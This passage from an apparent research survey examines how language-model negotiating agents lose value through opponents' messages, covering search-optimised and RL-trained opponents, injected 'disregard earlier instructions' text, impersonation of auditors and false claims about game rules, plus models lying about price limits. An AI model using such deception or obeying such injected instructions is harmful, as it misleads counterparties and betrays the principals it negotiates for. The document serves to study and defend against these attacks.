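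These averages understate the effect of disclosure because the agent had revealed the limit on its own in up to 42% of the original runs. Liu therefore also compared only the pairs in which the original run contained no disclosure and both runs ended in a deal. In those pairs, the added sentence worsened the agent's result by 0.30 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen. However, this comparison leaves out every negotiation in which the disclosure prevented a deal, and deals became 18 percentage points rarer for Gemma and 11 points rarer for Qwen.

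The loss a sentence causes also depends on who hears it. Liu's counterparty exploits a revealed limit more aggressively than today's language models usually do, and the same sentence would cause no loss against a counterparty that ignored it. A paired replay therefore measures the combined effect of a sentence and one opponent's response to it.

### Informed agents that mislead and still earn less

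*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies how well language models use such information against each other. A buyer and a seller haggled over one of ten groceries, such as a kilogram of rice or a can of tuna. In each of up to six rounds, both submitted a price and a message at the same time. They traded as soon as the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, and the buyer paid the midpoint of the two. If they never agreed, both got nothing.

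The researchers drew the reservation prices at random from ranges that always made a deal possible. For rice, the seller's reservation price was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's was between $2.10 and $3.00. In some trials both sides knew both reservation prices, and in others each side knew only its own. In the remaining trials, one side knew both, while the other knew its own and the range for its opponent's. Each of five models bargained with copies of itself 320 times, 80 under each of the four conditions.

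GPT-5.2 then used the transcripts to rate the informed agents' honesty about their own limits from 0 to 4, where 0 means outright lies, 1 means misleading but technically true claims, and 2 means withholding information without misleading anyone. It rated the uninformed agents' credulity on a similar scale, where 2 means evaluating claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

Game theory predicts that the informed side will get most of the surplus, for instance by making a final offer just inside the other side's limit. With every model, the uninformed side got most of it instead. The table shows that side's share and the average ratings.

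| Model | Share of uninformed buyer | Share of uninformed seller | Honesty of informed seller / buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer / seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 1.09 / 1.02 | 2.58 / 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.04 / 1.01 | 2.28 / 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 2.25 / 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 1.13 / 1.26 | 2.31 / 2.51 |
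| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.58 | 0.64 | 1.25 / 1.23 | 2.48 / 2.69 |

The informed agents misled listeners who were somewhat inclined to believe them, yet the price gaps favoured the uninformed side. The paper explains this inconsistently. In discussing the ratings, it attributes the gaps to informed agents being deceptive and uninformed ones being credulous, which supposedly made the uninformed side concede too much. If that were the cause, the gaps should favour the informed side.

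The paper's conclusion gives a better explanation. The informed side's false claims were not credible enough to move the price, but the uninformed side's opening offer did move it. A rough calculation shows how this could happen without any messages. Suppose the seller's limit for the rice is $1.65 and the buyer's is $2.55, each in the middle of its range. If each side opens with the most ambitious price it thinks the other might accept, an informed seller asks for $2.55, because it knows the buyer can't pay more. An uninformed buyer offers $1.20, because for all it knows the seller might accept that. If they then concede at the same speed, they meet at about $1.88, which gives the buyer 75% of the surplus. If both sides know both limits, the buyer opens at $1.65 and the seller at $2.55. If neither knows the other's limit, they open at $1.20 and $3.00. In both cases they meet at $2.10 and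 split the surplus evenly.

This roughly matches the results. Most of the models split the surplus fairly evenly when both sides had the same information, and the uninformed side got 58% to 70% when only the other side was informed. In this calculation, the informed agent does worse because it opens with a more reasonable price. It could avoid this by conceding more slowly, since it knows how far the other side can go, but the models apparently didn't do so.

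Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found something similar when two agents negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, colour and warranty. They sometimes gave one agent a ranked list of the other's priorities. Giving the list to the seller lowered the seller's average result and raised the buyer's. The agents' reasoning showed that they had correctly identified the other side's priorities early, but they tended to satisfy those priorities without asking for enough in return. The final deals followed the first price proposed much more closely than what the agents valued.

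Lying may still have helped the informed agents, who might have done even worse if they had told the truth. The experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues don't include a version without messages for comparison. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller said that an offer of $1.50 for a loaf of bread "barely covers the flour and time". It later claimed that it couldn't go below $2.30. Its real limit was $1.32, and it sold the loaf for $2.30, taking about three quarters of the surplus. The claim may have persuaded the buyer, or the buyer might have accepted that price anyway. Replaying the trial many times without that claim would show whether it made a difference.

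### A trained seller and bland messages

The models in those trials had no special training in bargaining. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher reward. The reward was the trained side's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They tried two algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, and at first trained only one side.

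The seller trained with CISPO pushed the average deal price past the buyer's reservation price, to 1.025 on a scale where 0 is the seller's limit and 1 is the buyer's. The buyer was the same untrained model throughout, and its average result fell from 0.631 to −0.029, so it would have done better to refuse every offer. The seller's aggression also lost it some deals, as the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell by about 28 percentage points.

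The results for the two algorithms don't fit well with the idea that the seller talked the buyer into these deals, even though the seller's honesty rating fell by 0.72 during training. The GRPO seller raised prices by 0.35 on the same scale, and the buyer's credulity rating rose by 0.46. The CISPO seller raised prices by more, 0.47, but the buyer's credulity didn't detectably change. If credulity were driving the losses, one would expect it to have risen more with the CISPO seller.

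When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it came to favour the seller in most conditions and reached fewer deals than before. The change did not show in the messages. In one example, the buyer could pay up to $6.17 for a bag of salt and the seller's limit was $4.52. Before training, both sides opened with pleasantries about a fair price, the buyer offered $6.17 and the seller asked for $5.50, so they settled at $5.84. After training, they exchanged nearly identical pleasantries, but the buyer offered $5.50 and the seller asked for $7.00. In the next round, they agreed on $6.50, which was 33 cents more than the buyer could afford.

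GPT-5.2 rated the untrained seller's honesty 2 in the salt negotiation and the trained seller's 0, even though their opening messages were equally bland. The trained seller's later messages may explain part of the difference. But the judge could also see the offers and the true limits, so a seller that talks about fairness while asking for an outrageous price may get a low rating because of the price. The falling honesty scores therefore don't by themselves show that training made the words more harmful. A better test would pair the trained seller's prices with the untrained model's messages and check whether the buyer still overpaid.

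### Begging, warmth and insults

Other researchers have deliberately changed the tone of a negotiation. In 2024, Bianchi and colleagues released NegotiationArena, a platform on which models played trading games and haggled over prices. Shah and colleagues cite its finding that behavioural cues could raise an agent's payoff by up to 20%. The agent did this by pretending to be desperate when negotiating with GPT-4. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

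Researchers at MIT later ran a much larger competition, with 182,812 negotiations, by Liang and Xu's count, between agents using prompts written by 286 people. Agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often, and they created more value when both parties could gain by trading one issue against another. But a prompt that makes an agent friendly can also make it concede sooner, so the competition can't isolate the effect of warm words the way an experiment with a fixed schedule of offers could.

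The same problem affects a test with hostile sellers in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to buy products as cheaply as possible, then had it and several untrained models bargain with sellers who begged, insulted them or refused to yield. A buyer's score was its share of the surplus if it made a deal within its budget and zero if there was no deal. A buyer scored −1 if it offered more than its budget or broke the required format.

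| Buyer | Neutral seller | Begging | Insulting | Unyielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Qwen model | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.4 with high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 with reasoning | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.02 |
| Same Qwen model, untrained | 0.01 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.37 |

The paper attributes the untrained models' poor results against the begging seller to "artificial empathy". But GPT-5.4 scored only 0.02 less against the begging seller than against the neutral one, while the trained buyer, which supposedly resisted manipulation, scored 0.07 less. GPT-5.4 did badly against the begging seller mainly because it did badly against every seller. Comparing each buyer's scores against the two sellers shows the effect of begging better than comparing the buyers with each other.

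Insults were associated with a much larger drop, of about 0.27 for both the trained buyer and GPT-5.4. The insults may not have caused all of it, because an insulting seller may also have asked for more money or conceded less. The unyielding seller was instructed to refuse nearly all offers, and a refusal is a move, so this seller would probably have had a similar effect if it had said nothing.

It is also unclear how much of the trained buyer's advantage came from its words. The paper describes the last phase of its training as the emergence of advanced persuasion, because the buyer opened with lower offers while still closing about 90% of possible deals. In one example, it had a budget of $56 for a beauty product. It offered $10, then $25, then $30, said that it could go no higher, and got the product for $30. Before training, the same model opened at $50 and offered its whole budget on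 the next turn. The trained buyer's claim that it could go no higher was false, but the seller might have accepted $30 after the same three offers without it. Repeating the test with the buyer's text removed would show how much of its advantage comes from persuasion and how much from starting low and raising its offers slowly.

### Ordinary counterparts and worst cases

For an agent that mostly deals with off-the-shelf models, these experiments suggest that bad offers are a bigger everyday problem than bad arguments. Sellers who always settle at their limit, and informed agents who let an ambitious opening price sway them, lose surplus that better resistance to lies would not recover. Their owners could help them more by improving their opening offers and concessions. The main exception is the injected instruction, which did substantial harm with a stock phrase that anyone could copy.

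It would be wrong to infer that the most damaging message does little harm. Suppose that message *m* costs the agent ℓ(*m*) and that ordinary opponents send it with probability P(*m*). Leaving aside any changes in the offers, an experiment that averages over ordinary conversations estimates

Σ over *m* of P(*m*) · ℓ(*m*)

while an opponent that wants to do damage would choose the message with the largest ℓ(*m*). The two can be very far apart. If one opponent in a hundred happens to use the argument that makes the agent in the 100-split accept 5, the average loss is 0.25, although the argument costs 25 every time. In an experiment with 80 negotiations, there is a 45% chance that nobody uses it at all.

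Useful messages can hide the weakness even in a large experiment. Suppose that in ten out of a hundred negotiations, talking helps the two sides reach an even split they would otherwise have missed. The agent gains 20 each time, or 2 per negotiation on average. Talking then appears to bring the agent a net 1.75 per negotiation, and switching off the channel would make its results worse, much as it did in Liang and Xu's supply-chain game. The agent would still lose 25 whenever somebody used the argument.

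Researchers could learn more from the same data by reporting, along with the averages, how often each side accepts a deal worse than no deal, with and without messages. This would reveal rare disasters, but only those caused by messages that ordinary opponents already send. To find the others, researchers need an opponent that targets one particular agent and searches for messages that get that agent to accept such deals.

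## Training an opponent to find the most damaging messages

An opponent looking for the message that hurts an agent most can't try all 10^1000 possible messages of 200 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test, and the opponent can't tell from a message's wording how much it will hurt a particular agent. The opponent therefore has to search by trying some messages, keeping the ones that work and trying variations on them.

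### What a search can establish

Suppose a search produces an opponent σ̂. Exploitability takes the worst case over all opponents, and σ̂ is only one of them, so

*r* − *u*(π, σ̂) ≤ *L*(π)

The loss that σ̂ causes is therefore a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If a search finds an argument that makes the agent in the 100-split accept 20, the agent's exploitability is at least 10. It could be 25, because the search may have missed an argument that makes the agent accept 5.

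Luck can inflate the measured loss. If researchers test 60 equally good opponents and report the score of the highest-scoring one, that score will be too high on average. They can avoid this by testing that opponent again in new games and reporting only those results.

The goal of the search also affects which messages it finds. An opponent trained to maximise its own profit still gives a valid lower bound, but the search may discard messages that do more harm, such as an argument that works only one time in ten.

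The rules of the test can also hide a weakness. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the environment blocks any reply in which the seller goes below its cost. This stops the buyer from learning to rely on the seller's mistakes, but we also can't tell from the training whether the buyer's messages could have pushed the seller below cost.

Researchers ran into these problems in board games and poker before they applied such searches to language. *Approximate exploitability* trains a neural network to guide a search through possible continuations of a game against a fixed player. In two small games where the most an opponent can win is known exactly, the method achieved between 86% and almost 100% of that amount. In a simplified version of no-limit poker, it achieved 99% against a player that acts at random but only 69% against one that always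 calls. An older method designed for poker achieved 65% against the random player and 99% against the one that always calls. A search that works well against one player may therefore do badly against another, even a very simple one.

In chess, the method learned to beat a program trained on 50,000 batches of positions, but not versions trained on 100,000 or more. The researchers think it never happened to win against the stronger versions, so it had nothing to learn from. Those versions may still have had weaknesses. A search for damaging messages has the same problem when an agent refuses every bad offer, because a refusal doesn't show which message came closest to working.

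In Go, the method found a weakness in a strong program. The trained opponent kept playing until the board was almost full, and the program then passed in a position it wrongly evaluated as won. Human players would have removed the opponent's dead stones and given the program the win, but the computer's scoring rule counted those stones. This kind of weakness is hard to find by playing ordinary opponents, because they have no reason to aim for such a position.

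Gemp and colleagues applied this kind of search to dialogue. Their algorithm extends a menu of tones by sampling new ones, testing each against the current mix of strategies, and adding the one with the highest payoff. Researchers can check every option in a finite menu, which makes guarantees possible.

### A search guided only by profit

Wang and colleagues searched over longer instructions. GPT-5.2 played the opponent throughout, and the search changed only what it was told before the game. The procedure had five steps:

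1. Start with basic instructions that explain the rules and tell the opponent to maximise its own payoff.
2. Write three variants of each set of instructions in the current pool.
3. Play each variant against the target several times, without changing the target.
4. Keep the four variants that earned the highest average profit as the next pool.
5. After five rounds, select the most profitable variant.

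These settings allow at most 60 variants for each target. The search used only the opponent's profit as feedback, with no suggested tactics and no judge reading the conversations. Afterwards, the original and optimised opponents each played 20 new games against the target.

The researchers did this for six target models in four games: the 100-split, an auction, a trade and a shared project. In the auction, two bidders each valued an item at 30 and could talk before submitting sealed bids, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. In the trade, the opponent wanted to rent a computer chip for a day, which was worth 80 to the opponent and cost the target 40 to provide. In the shared project, each player gained 70 if their combined contributions reached 100, and otherwise both got their money back.

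The table shows the opponent's average profit before and after the search.

| Target | 100-split | Auction | Trade | Shared project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 → 65.0 | 12.2 → 29.2 | 29.1 → 60.3 | 14.5 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 → 64.5 | 14.5 → 20.5 | 25.7 → 48.8 | 21.0 → 45.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 → 57.9 | 6.8 → 24.1 | 24.6 → 48.5 | 17.3 → 39.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 → 55.3 | 9.2 → 27.6 | 24.8 → 45.3 | 16.0 → 37.8 |
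| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 → 42.4 | 4.5 → 27.4 | 19.7 → 40.5 | 19.8 → 30.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 → 39.1 | 7.6 → 16.8 | 17.9 → 36.8 | 16.5 → 31.3 |

The opponent's profit rose in all 24 cases. (The averages are a safer guide than the confidence intervals the paper prints beside the gains. For GPT-OSS-120B in the 100-split, the interval runs from 65.0 to 65.0, although the gain was 44.5.)

For all the targets except GPT-5.2, the two sides' average payoffs in the 100-split after the search add up to exactly 40, the surplus from a single deal, so these five targets made a deal in all 20 games. They lost between 2.4 and 25 on average, whereas walking away would have earned them zero.

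A target in this game can't lose more than its cost of 30. The search therefore gives a narrow range for GPT-OSS-120B, whose exploitability relative to no deal is between about 25 and 30. The range is much wider for GPT-5.2, which lost 13.1 on average, and a longer search might have found a far more damaging opponent.

GPT-OSS-120B did at least as badly in the shared project. The opponent earned 70 every time, which is possible only if it contributed nothing and the target contributed the whole 100 to a project worth 70 to the target.

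In the auction, the opponent won an item worth 30 for less than 1 on average against GPT-OSS-120B. This looks similar to the earlier results, but the target's payoff doesn't fall below its security value, which is zero because the other bidder can always bid 30. A target talked into bidding almost nothing only gives up a surplus it might have won.

### The tactics that survived the search

Besides appealing to urgency and inventing limits, the optimised opponents opened with extreme offers and asked for the target's lowest price. In the auction, some suggested that both sides bid low, then bid higher themselves. Others posed as an auditor or the organiser of the test.

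Wang and colleagues present most of this as ordinary negotiation rather than prompt injection, but some of their published examples tell the target to disregard its earlier instructions. They sorted the messages from the 100-split into six groups by similarity. Messages in one group propose an even split, while the examples for three others include instructions to disregard earlier ones. The grouping doesn't measure how much the target lost to each kind of message, so it can't show how much of the loss came from arguments and how much from prompt injection.

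It makes sense that a search for profit would favour fake instructions and false claims about the rules, because no information about the opponent would make a share of 5 worth accepting.

### Protecting the target with written rules

Wang and colleagues then used the damaging conversations to protect the targets. They selected games in which the target had ended below zero. This criterion doesn't work for the auction, so there they selected games in which the opponent had earned at least 25. They asked the target model to summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, added the rules to the target's instructions, and had it play the same optimised opponent again. The table shows the target's average payoff in the 100-split.

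| Target | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

All six averages became positive, as did those in the trade and the shared project. In the auction, the opponent no longer earned 25 or more in any game. This is a large improvement for a few lines of text. The targets still earned much less than the 20 they would get from an even split, possibly just because they refused many of a greedy opponent's offers.

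Adding rules to a target changes its policy, so its exploitability has to be measured again. The opponent in this test had learned to beat the old policy, and the rules came from that opponent's attacks, so it would be fairer to run the whole search again against the protected target. Wang and colleagues report that most protected targets still did well against re-optimised opponents and that a minority needed further rounds of protection, but they describe this evidence as preliminary and give no numbers.

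### The missing silent opponent

The rise from 20.5 to 65 combines the effects of words and offers, and the study includes no optimised opponent that had to stay silent.

Searching again with the opponent's message field left empty would be far easier. If offers are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the opponent has five turns, there are about 10^10 possible sequences of offers, compared with 10^5000 sequences of five 200-token messages. An opponent that repeats the same offer has only 101 options, and testing each 20 times would take 2,020 negotiations. Researchers could therefore estimate the worst loss a silent opponent can cause quite well. The search with messages would be more likely to miss the worst case, so the difference between the two estimated losses would probably understate the talk-induced loss.

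They could also replay the optimised opponent's offers with neutral text in place of its messages. If GPT-OSS-120B still accepted a share of 5, its owner would know that the arguments were unnecessary.

Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *GameTalk*, devised a measure that partly separates the two effects. They trained a small Llama model to talk with an untrained copy of itself before playing games such as rock-paper-scissors. Their measure, *leverage opportunity*, is

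LO = max over π of E[*u*(π, σ_move)]

Here σ_move is how the other player will choose its move after the conversation, and *u* is the trained player's payoff. LO is the highest average payoff the trained player could get from its own move, whether or not it makes the best choice. With 2 points for a win and 1 for a draw, LO is 1 against a player who chooses evenly at random and 2 against one whose move is certain.

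LO was already 1.58 before training. One training method raised the share of games won from 31% to 73%, while LO fell slightly to 1.51. The trained player evidently won more because it chose better moves, not because its words made the other player easier to beat. A player trained with another method raised LO to 1.73 but won only 51% of games, so it left the other player more open to exploitation but took less advantage of this.

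Messages mattered more when the researchers banned the trained player from playing paper. Training on the game's result alone raised the win rate from 17% to 42% and left LO almost unchanged. When the researchers also rewarded a high LO, LO rose from 1.18 to 1.50 and the win rate reached 56%. But LO doesn't fully isolate the effect of messages either, because a model that tends to play rock is predictable even without them. The researchers also estimated LO by asking models for their move probabilities without the private reasoning that normally precedes a move.

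### Opponents that learn to lie about the rules

Researchers can train the opponent model itself instead of rewriting its instructions. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained an opponent this way in Trust-and-Split, a game that rewards honest talk but also gives players a reason to cheat.

Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands are always different. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, and then both secretly claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to ten or less, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, the game divides the coins in proportion to the claims. Both hands and both claims are revealed before the next round.

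Players do best together if they tell the truth and give all the coins to whoever values them more. Each then averages 50 per round. A player who doesn't trust the other can always claim all ten coins, which secures at least five. Five coins are worth 50 with the winning hand and 5 with the losing one, for an average of 27.5. An opponent who also claims everything can keep the player from getting more, so the security value is 27.5 per round.

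The researchers trained several versions of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Those trained to maximise their own payoff became *defectors*, which told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins, so a lie detector would not have flagged their messages. Those trained to maximise the two players' combined payoff became *cooperators*. The researchers trained a third group with Advantage Alignment, a method that rewards an agent for treating its opponent as the opponent has treated it. The table shows average payoffs per round.

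| Agent | Opponent | Agent's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Defector | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Defector | Defector | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Defector | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Against a defector, the cooperator earned 10 less than its security value. The opponent earned only 0.7 more by defecting than a cooperator would have earned in its place, but the agent earned 32.4 less as a result.

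The cooperator also lost more than its generosity alone would explain. If it had claimed nothing with the losing hand and everything with the winning one, it would have averaged 25. It averaged 17.5, so it received at most 3.5 coins on average with the winning hand, although it could have secured five. It must often have claimed too little when the coins were worth most to it. It may have misread who had the winning hand, but the payoffs alone don't show whether it did.

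Not all such losses required messages. In a similar game without messages, where everyone could see how much each player valued the items, an agent that always cooperated earned 68.3 against a defector, though it could have guaranteed itself 82.5 by claiming everything.

The researchers also trained an opponent specifically against GPT-OSS-120B, which they set to use little reasoning. The opponent started badly but began to exploit the larger model after roughly 50 training steps. It sometimes got the better deal by lying about which hand wins, for example by saying that scissors beats rock and that it therefore valued the coins more and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In the conversation the researchers print, GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning to do arithmetic and didn't consider that the opponent might be deceiving it.

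It is common knowledge that rock beats scissors, so the model had the information it needed to resist. An opponent trained against GPT-5 nano found the same trick after about 150 steps, although the researchers ran that experiment only once. Both these opponents and those of Wang and colleagues arrived at false claims about the rules, even though these learned by changing their weights and Wang's learned by rewriting instructions.

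### How reciprocity limits the loss

The Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 with each other. Against defectors, they earned only 1.3 less than the security value. They cooperated as long as the opponent did and claimed more after the opponent took too much.

This behaviour comes from a change to the training signal. Let *A*ₜ be how much better the agent did from round *t* onwards than it did in comparable games, and let *B*ₜ be the same quantity for its opponent. Ordinary training makes the agent's action in round *t* more likely when *A*ₜ is positive. Advantage Alignment uses

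*A*ₜ + βγ *B*ₜ Σ over *k* < *t* of γ^(*t*−*k*) *A*ₖ

β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ is slightly below 1, so recent rounds count more. Suppose giving away coins costs the agent 1 and gains the opponent 4, and set β and γ to 1 for simplicity. If earlier rounds went well for the agent and their *A* values add up to 3, the signal is −1 + 4 × 3 = 11, and the agent becomes more likely to share. If they add up to −3, the signal is −1 + 4 × (−3) = −13, and the agent becomes less likely to share.

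Reciprocity limits exploitation because a reciprocal agent stops trusting an opponent that betrays it. For example, an agent might trust its opponent until the first betrayal and claim all ten coins from then on. It would lose at most 50 in the betrayal round compared with what it could have secured, or 5 per round over a ten-round game. An agent that never stops trusting could lose 50 every time it holds the winning hand.

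The agent also keeps most of the benefit of communication. A player can't tell from its own hand who has the winning one, so two players who ignored each other's messages would have little basis for deciding who should take the coins. An agent that listens to its opponent as long as the opponent's claims prove true can earn far more than 27.5. The opponent also benefits from honesty, since defectors earned 30.0 against Advantage Alignment agents, while those agents earned 41.6 with each other.

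When Piche and colleagues trained new opponents against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, the opponents learned to cooperate. This is encouraging, but as with the search against the stronger chess programs, failing to find an exploit doesn't show that none exists. The researchers say they offer no worst-case guarantee. An opponent could, for instance, be honest for nine rounds and lie in the last, when the agent can no longer respond. The agents are also fairly forgiving. In one printed game, the agent went back to cooperating two rounds after punishing the opponent, so a patient opponent might cheat more than once.

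The training was unreliable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split produced greedy agents. If those two earned 27.5 with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46, so the method works better than its average suggests when training succeeds. Training a different model, Olmo 3 7B, failed in all three runs.

Reciprocity also needs later rounds and some way to discover lies. Trust-and-Split reveals both hands after every round. In a single round of the 100-split, an agent that accepts 5 has no chance to respond. The owner of a shop agent may never learn that a customer's sad story was false.

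### Messages that disrupt learning

The targets so far could not learn from one game to the next. If an agent keeps training on its own experience, messages can also affect what it learns. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2023) studied this with small neural networks that learned to balance a pole, swing up a pendulum, move a robot arm or play a simple version of the video game Breakout.

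The adversary could only add a few extra numbers to what the learner observed. It couldn't hide anything, change the task or its rewards, or see what the learner did. During a training run, the same situation always produced the same message, and the adversary improved only between runs. To improve it, Lu and colleagues trained many learners from scratch, measured how badly each did, and adjusted the messages accordingly. This took more than eight million learners for the pole-balancing task.

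The adversary made learners do much worse than they did with random messages or none. An ally trained in the same way, but to help, made them learn faster. In another experiment, the adversary's messages during training taught the learner hidden associations. The adversary could later exploit these with new messages to steer a robot arm to a target of its choosing, almost as well as if it had controlled the arm directly.

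Lu and colleagues proved that messages can't affect a learner that stores a separate entry for every combination of situation and message, provided its entries start out the same for every message. This is because what it learns about one combination never changes its entry for another. They also proved that a learner guaranteed to find the best policy in any task of this kind will still find it, although the messages may slow it down.

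Neural networks lack this protection because they use the same weights in every situation. Learning from one moment can undo what the network learned from another, and the researchers found signs that the adversary's messages made this happen more. This helps explain why the value-of-information argument fails here. A learner could have ignored the extra numbers, but its training didn't reliably teach it to.

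An adversary that adapted during the learner's training did less harm, even though it could vary its messages at random and practise against the current learner. It looked only for immediate damage, and the learner eventually ignored it.

The definition of exploitability can cover these losses if the agent's policy includes its learning rule, since that rule also determines what the agent does next based on everything it has seen. The game then has to include the whole training period. It is unclear how well the results carry over to language models, because the messages were strings of numbers and the learners were tiny. But if a company retrains its negotiating agent on past conversations, its opponents will have written part of the training data.

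### Why ordinary conversations look safer

The study by Wang and colleagues found both these losses and the seemingly conflicting result that switching off messages hardly changed the average outcome. GPT-5.2 with its original instructions earned about 20 from every target in the 100-split, which looks like ordinary, harmless bargaining. The same model earned 65 from one of those targets after a search through at most 60 sets of instructions. The targets had the same weaknesses both times, but the original instructions had not been selected to exploit them.

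An opponent can use a search to find damaging arguments that rarely arise by chance, and then use them reliably. If one set of instructions in a hundred produces a damaging argument, an opponent that tries 60 sets at random has a 45% chance of finding such a set. If it finds one, it can use it in every later negotiation. A search that builds on partial successes should do better than random guessing.

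The two kinds of experiment also gave similar results about which messages are dangerous. In Liu's benchmark, injected instructions did more harm than any other tactic, while false deadlines had no detectable effect on average. The searches repeatedly produced fake instructions and false rules. By contrast, the off-the-shelf models studied by Miceli-Barone and colleagues mostly misled each other about their price limits and gained little from it.

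Some of the difference may have nothing to do with words, because the optimised opponents probably made much lower offers than ordinary ones.

The figure that matters more to an agent's owner depends on whether opponents can practise. A customer who negotiates once with an unfamiliar agent resembles the opponents in the ordinary experiments. Someone who can run the same model at home, or negotiate with it thousands of times, is closer to the trained ones. Practice is inexpensive. Piche and colleagues trained the opponent that beat GPT-OSS-120B in about 56 hours on a single H100 chip, and the one that beat GPT-5 nano cost about $300 in fees on top of similar computing time. An opponent needs this training only once, even if thousands of people use the same agent.

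## Upper limits on what messages can cost an agent

A search for damaging messages gives only a lower bound on what an agent can lose. An upper limit requires a proof that also covers messages nobody has tried.

Upper limits on the loss from messages can be proved because payoffs depend only on moves. An opponent's message can therefore hurt an agent with a fixed policy only by changing the agent's later moves or by getting the agent to reveal something that helps the opponent choose its own moves. Limiting how far messages can change the agent's moves and what the agent can reveal therefore limits the loss, whatever the messages contain.

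### Ignoring every message

An agent's talk-induced loss is the extra damage an opponent can do by talking. This loss is zero if a program deletes the opponent's text before the agent sees it and the agent sends nothing back.

To prove this, we can build a silent opponent from any talking one. The silent opponent composes each message the talking one would have sent, without sending it, and then makes the move the talking one would have made. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it makes the same moves with the same probabilities against both and earns the same on average. A silent opponent can therefore cause any loss that a talking one can.

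Because the agent also sends nothing informative, its worst loss in the extended game equals its worst loss in the base game, which researchers can often calculate. This does not hold for the rock-paper-scissors player that announces each throw, because the base-game figure excludes the loss its announcements cause. The proof covers only a single opponent, since several opponents can do harm by messaging each other. It also requires that the text never reach the agent, so telling a language model to ignore what it reads does not guarantee the same result.

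An agent that can't receive messages loses every benefit of communication, including the gains from cooperation in the stag hunt and Trust-and-Split and the information in a slightly biased speaker's claims. It also can't do some jobs at all. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs. If it can't read the bug reports, which strangers write, it has to guess what is wrong in thousands of files.

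### A rule that refuses bad deals

A less drastic method leaves the conversation unrestricted but uses a program outside the language model to block any acceptance or binding proposal that would leave the agent below its reservation price. Every game of the 100-split then ends either with no deal, worth 0, or with a share *s* of at least 30, worth *s* − 30. Neither payoff is negative, so the loss of 25 can no longer occur. This proof doesn't depend on the messages, so it holds for arguments, fake instructions and anything else an opponent might write.

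Liu tested such a program with one model, Qwen3.5-9B, and compared it with two sets of written instructions. One was a checklist of the agent's duties, and the other was a long list of loyalty rules from an earlier benchmark. The table shows percentages of all episodes.

| Version of the agent | Deals | Deals below the client's limit | Breaches of confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 59 | 4 | 54 |
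| Checklist of duties | 55 | 3 | 49 |
| Loyalty rules | 26 | 3 | 35 |
| Program that checks binding steps | 54 | 0 | 57 |

Only the program eliminated deals below the client's limit. The loyalty rules prevented more than half of all deals, but most of the deals below the limit still went through. The program did not improve confidentiality because it never checks what the agent writes, so an agent with this protection can still reveal its limit.

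A refusal rule also doesn't protect surplus. Suppose an agent would hold out for 50 against a silent opponent, for a surplus of 20, but accepts 30 after hearing a sad story. The rule allows this deal. An opponent that wants money would offer 50 if it had to stay silent, so talking costs the agent 20. The talk-induced loss is still zero because it compares worst cases, and a silent opponent trying to harm the agent can also leave it with no surplus by never making an acceptable offer.

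The owner can protect some surplus by setting the floor above the reservation price, at the risk of losing deals. Suppose the most the opponent can afford to give is equally likely to be anything from 30 to 70, and that it always talks the agent down to the floor *f*. The agent's average surplus is then

(*f* − 30)(70 − *f*)/40

A floor of 30 earns nothing, a floor of 40 earns 7.5, and a floor of 50 earns 10, which is the maximum. But with a floor of 50, half of the possible deals fall through.

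A more serious problem arises when the rule uses numbers from the conversation. Suppose the opponent convinces the agent that a job costing 30 will cost only 5. An offer of 5 then matches the agent's estimate, so the rule allows the deal and the agent again loses 25. False claims about quality cause the same kind of loss for a buyer that relies on the seller to learn what a product is worth.

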